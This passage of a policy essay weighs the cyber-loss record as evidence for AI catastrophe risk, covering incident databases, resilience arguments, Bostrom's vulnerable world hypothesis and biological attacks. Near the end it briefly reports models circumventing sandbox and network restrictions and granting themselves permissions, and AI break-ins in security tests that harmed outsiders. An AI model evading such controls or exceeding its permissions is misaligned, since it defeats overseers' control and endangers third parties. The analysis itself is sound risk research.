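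In RAND's study, the mix of problems attributed to generative AI depends on whether researchers count incidents or lawsuits. Of 713 incidents, 599 (84%) concerned misinformation or deepfakes, while 150 of 249 lawsuits (60%) concerned intellectual property or how developers had trained their models. Neither collection is a representative sample of losses. Deepfakes are easy to notice because their makers usually publish them, while a firm that loses money on a bad automated decision can often keep quiet. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) warns of reporting bias in incident databases. One database it describes, AIAAIC, counts only events that have become public.

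Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, come closest to measuring how unequal AI harms are. They calculated versions of the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, for 1,498 incidents from MIT's tracker, which rates the severity of ten kinds of harm in each incident. Harms to the environment, infrastructure, property, people's bodies and democracy were the most concentrated.

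That result is suggestive, because a catastrophe would probably involve at least one of these harms. But the ratings only rank incidents by severity. A "severe" harm could be twice or a thousand times as bad as a "moderate" one, and the tail index depends on that ratio. A category may also score high partly because few incidents cause that kind of harm.

The record for autonomous vehicles has a similar limitation. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), 96% of incidents from 2014 to 2025 were rated negligible or minor, and only three were rated substantial. One of the three involved the navigation app Waze during a wildfire and was not a typical driverless-car accident. The researchers gave each substantial incident a weight of 10. The weighted total rose somewhat over time while the number of incidents levelled off, but the rise was not significant at the 5% level.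 The fixed weight also limits how much any one incident can count, so these figures could not show a heavy tail.

Evidence of losses in dollars is even scarcer. Allianz Commercial has AI-related claims worth millions of euros, and expects that such cases could cost the insurance industry around $100 million in total, about a thirtieth of the insured loss from NotPetya. AI would not yet rank among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers. Insurers that specialise in AI put the largest developers' potential legal liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, but these insurers want to sell cover for those liabilities.

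The smallest of the individual losses in CyberCube's framework is Deloitte Australia's partial refund for a report that cost about A$440,000 and contained invented citations. Cruise paid $8 million to $12 million after its robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, a Florida jury awarded $243 million against Tesla over a death involving its Autopilot software, and Anthropic settled a copyright case for $1.5 billion. Together with the deepfake fraud at Arup, these cases total roughly $1.8 billion, and the Anthropic settlement is more than four fifths of that. A heavy tail would look like this, but CyberCube chose the cases as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate how common each size of loss is. The settlement, like Facebook's $5 billion penalty, is also a poor measure of the damage that a technical failure can do.

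*Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports signs that AI incidents are becoming rarer relative to use, while the worst ones are becoming more serious. Its index of incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while use grew about 4.5-fold a year, so incidents per use fell by about 80%. As evidence of growing severity, it contrasts a chatbot's invention of an airline refund policy in 2022 with recent lawsuits over deaths. However, if α is 0.9, this fourfold increase in incidents would make the typical largest loss almost five times as big even if the tail stayed the same. The report describes its data as too noisy for strong conclusions.

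Nobody can responsibly estimate a tail index from this material. Even the cyber databases, which contain far more recorded costs, are not enough to establish whether the mean loss is finite. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, advises analysts to report tail measures only if they have a defensible loss distribution, and otherwise to describe a severe but plausible scenario and ask whether the organisation could withstand it.

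### The hopeful reading

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make the fullest case that cyber gives grounds for optimism about AI, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. The internet created new kinds of attack, including worms that did billions of dollars of damage. Software companies responded by paying outsiders to report flaws, building safer browsers and operating systems, testing code automatically and getting better at distributing patches. These defences worked wherever an attack came from. Governments did not respond by restricting access to computers.

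Kapoor and Narayanan also discuss fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. For years, fuzzers have been far better than people at finding some flaws, and anybody can download them. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to the systems they were testing.

Fuzzing is a good precedent for AI that finds flaws, but a weaker one for AI that carries out attacks. A fuzzer can show that a program crashes, but a person then has to turn the crash into a break-in and decide what to do inside the network. The best AI models can now do all of this in a simulated company. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier transitions were painful, that teenagers could once bring down leading websites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended.

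Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call the general approach resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. The earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology* proposed resilience as the overall strategy for catastrophic risks from AI, and *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) describes it as the most neglected defence. They expect capable models to keep improving and to remain widely available, so they want defences that do not depend on controlling the models.

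*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes adaptation as a cycle in which society identifies risks, chooses responses and carries them out. A response can avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it or remedy its effects. For cyber attacks, arrests are a form of avoidance, patches are a defence and backups are a remedy. For other AI harms, the paper suggests remedies such as restarting a power grid after a complete shutdown or rerunning a manipulated election.

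People have also learned from deadly failures. In the 1970s about one patient in 10,000 died under anaesthesia. American anaesthetists and their insurers began to pool data on malpractice claims and promote safer practices, and by the 1990s the rate had fallen to one in 100,000, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. This work was probably a major reason for the fall, though not the only one. Each operation put only one patient at risk, so the profession survived its failures and could learn from them.

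AI developers can learn faster than that. The same report estimates that it takes about eight months to develop an AI system, put it into use and learn from the results, compared with about ten years for cars and fifty for nuclear power plants. But it also reports that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, by the time developers had learned from one cycle, agents could complete tasks four times as long as when it began.

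A heavy tail does not by itself imply that ruin is close. If Henderson and colleagues' power law for cyber events with several victims held for much larger losses, an event costing $10 trillion to $20 trillion would happen about once in 4,600 years. With ten times as many events, it would happen about once in 460 years. Even a loss of that size, comparable to the extreme Lloyd's payments attack, would cause a terrible recession rather than the end of a society. These figures are very rough, but they show that anyone arguing that ruin is imminent has to assume a different process from the one that produced past cyber losses.

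### The worried reading

There are several reasons to expect AI losses to follow a different process from cyber losses. One is that AI could do irreversible damage when used for purposes other than cyberattacks, such as designing weapons or running physical equipment. Most cyber damage has been reversible, though researchers attribute some deaths to ransomware in American hospitals.

Groups planning mass harm have also had to recruit skilled people, any of whom could refuse, make mistakes or inform the police. AI that does the work of these recruits would remove this protection as well as the cost of hiring them. Almost all of the cyber record dates from when the protection was in place.

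Luck is another reason for caution, since the kill switch that stopped WannaCry in 2017 was discovered by accident, which is not evidence of control. Even the Cambridge researchers' unlucky version of the attack would have cost only a few billion dollars, so worse luck would not have changed the conclusion that society can cope with cyber attacks, but luck matters much more for risks where the unlucky outcome is ruin.

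People's reactions could also multiply the damage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes a hypothetical AI disaster that does about $100 billion of direct damage but costs the United States several trillion dollars in lost output, because insurers withdraw cover and businesses stop adopting AI. It compares this to the collapse of terrorism insurance after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which held up construction and air travel until governments stepped in. Nothing similar followed NotPetya. The estimate depends on an assumed chain of reactions, and the corresponding author works for a company that insures AI, so the paper is better evidence that reactions could multiply the damage than of how much they would.

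Bostrom (2019) gives the most general version of this worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. For example, if anybody could have made a nuclear bomb from household materials, a few people would probably have used one. Bostrom argues that the world would be unprepared for such a technology because states can't reliably prevent small groups from using it, countries can't reliably cooperate on global dangers, and some people would want to cause destruction.

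Many people have had cyber attack tools for decades, and plenty have used them, including a government that released NotPetya with little control over where it went. This supports Bostrom's assumption about motives. But the tools were never destructive enough to be a black ball. Bostrom sets the threshold for devastation at the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade. The extreme Lloyd's payments attack would cost about 3% of output over five years. The cyber record therefore shows what happens when many people can do moderate harm, but it is very limited evidence of what would happen if they could do extreme harm.

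Bostrom's argument is conditional, though, and does not show that a black ball exists or that AI will produce one. His possible remedies, much stronger policing and global governance, carry their own dangers, including tyranny.

### Differences that matter

The table compares cyber losses with other harms from AI.

| | Cyber losses so far | Other AI harms | Compared with cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
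| Repair | Victims can usually restore data and replace money | Nobody can restore lives | Worse |
| Correction | Software makers often release a patch within days | A provider can change or withdraw a model that it hosts, but nobody can recall a released one | Mixed |
| Labour | Skilled people planned and ran the worst attacks | AI may do much of the work | Worse |
| Independent action | Most malware follows fixed instructions | AI agents may choose harmful actions that nobody requested | Worse |
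| Defence | Defenders can use attackers' tools to find and fix flaws | AI can also speed up detection, treatment and repair, but often more slowly than it fixes software | Mixed |
| Physical steps | Most attacks need only computers | Some of the worst harms need materials, equipment and practical skill | Better |

The contrast between patches and models is less sharp than it seems. A patch protects only those who install it, as WannaCry's victims found, but when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, all the model's users lost access at once. The main problem is downloadable models. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* notes that users can cheaply remove some models' safeguards, and that thieves could steal a closed model's weights. If a downloadable model turns out to be dangerous, society can only defend against its uses.

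Models that act on their own have the least precedent in cyber. A worm can spread further than its maker intended, but it doesn't look for new ways around an obstacle. Anthropic told investors before its stock market listing that its models had been seen "circumventing network and sandbox restrictions" and giving themselves permissions, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. The AI break-ins during security tests in 2026 harmed outsiders whom nobody meant to attack.

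Human oversight may reduce the risk of physical harm. Eling found that incidents in one database involved physical harm more than twice as often when the system had no human oversight as when people fully supervised it. The difference could partly reflect what the systems do, since a self-driving vehicle is more likely to injure someone than a program that drafts letters.

### A biological attack as a contrasting case

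An engineered disease would spread according to the same mathematics as a computer worm. But patches protected most computers from WannaCry, while a new pathogen might be able to infect almost anyone. Differences between computer systems also limit how far malware can spread, and people's bodies differ much less.

Biological remedies also take longer than software patches. PHP's maintainers took days to publish a fix. The first COVID-19 vaccines reached the public in 2020, about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was very fast by earlier standards. AI may shorten the design of a vaccine, but manufacturers still have to make billions of doses and health workers have to give them. Scientists who find a weakness in the human immune system also usually cannot remove it the way a defender can remove a flaw in a program.

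*Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts American losses from COVID-19 at about $20 trillion, roughly 2,000 times the White House's estimate for NotPetya. A disease that probably nobody designed as a weapon has cost more than any of the cyber scenarios would. It did not end civilisation either, but someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible might choose a deadlier pathogen.

Biology also has protections that cyber lacks. Kapoor and Narayanan stress that information is only one step in a biological attack. The attacker also needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skills that are hard to learn from a text. Each step is a chance to stop the attack, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. A worm's author needs none of this and can copy the finished weapon for free. A biological attack is therefore probably harder to carry out than a cyber attack, but also much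 harder to recover from. This makes a long record of frequent, survivable cyber attacks a poor basis for estimating how likely a biological attack is or how much damage it would do.

### Rules for losses and rules for ruin

In their paper on the precautionary principle, Taleb and colleagues would use ordinary cost-benefit analysis for risks of limited loss. Where the worst outcome is ruin for everyone, they want people to prove that what they are introducing is safe. They exempt local uses of nuclear energy, for example, from this stricter rule, because the harm from an accident would be large but far from global.

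By that standard, nearly all cyber risk belongs under the rules for losses, and so does most of what AI incident databases record. A self-spreading pathogen belongs under the rules for ruin. But one general-purpose model might help with a marketing email, a network intrusion and a pathogen, so a rule for its most dangerous use affects all its other uses.

Kapoor and Narayanan oppose strict controls on models partly for this reason. They also doubt that controls would last, since open models are only months behind the best closed ones. If so, restrictions can give defenders a few more months but cannot replace defences. Taleb and colleagues could reply that a few months matter a great deal if the alternative is ruin. The disagreement depends mostly on whether AI will make such an attack feasible and how much society can prepare in the time that restrictions provide, and the cyber record does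 not settle either question.

The institutional precedent is least comforting when it comes to preparation. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) treats cyber security, nuclear safety and pandemic preparedness as the most relevant models for handling AI crises, but those fields built trust and cooperation over decades, and often after a shock. For instance, American nuclear operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and serious incidents declined sharply. The accident partly melted a reactor core but released little radiation, so the industry survived it and could treat it as a warning. The paper argues that governments and AI companies will have to organise before they have had such a warning.

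Some preparations are worthwhile under either view. DNA screening and a tested plan for restarting the power grid would help whether or not an attacker used AI, and the grid plan would also help after a storm. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have been slow to pay for such measures, which require many agencies to cooperate, and that this makes restricting a few AI companies look tempting by comparison.
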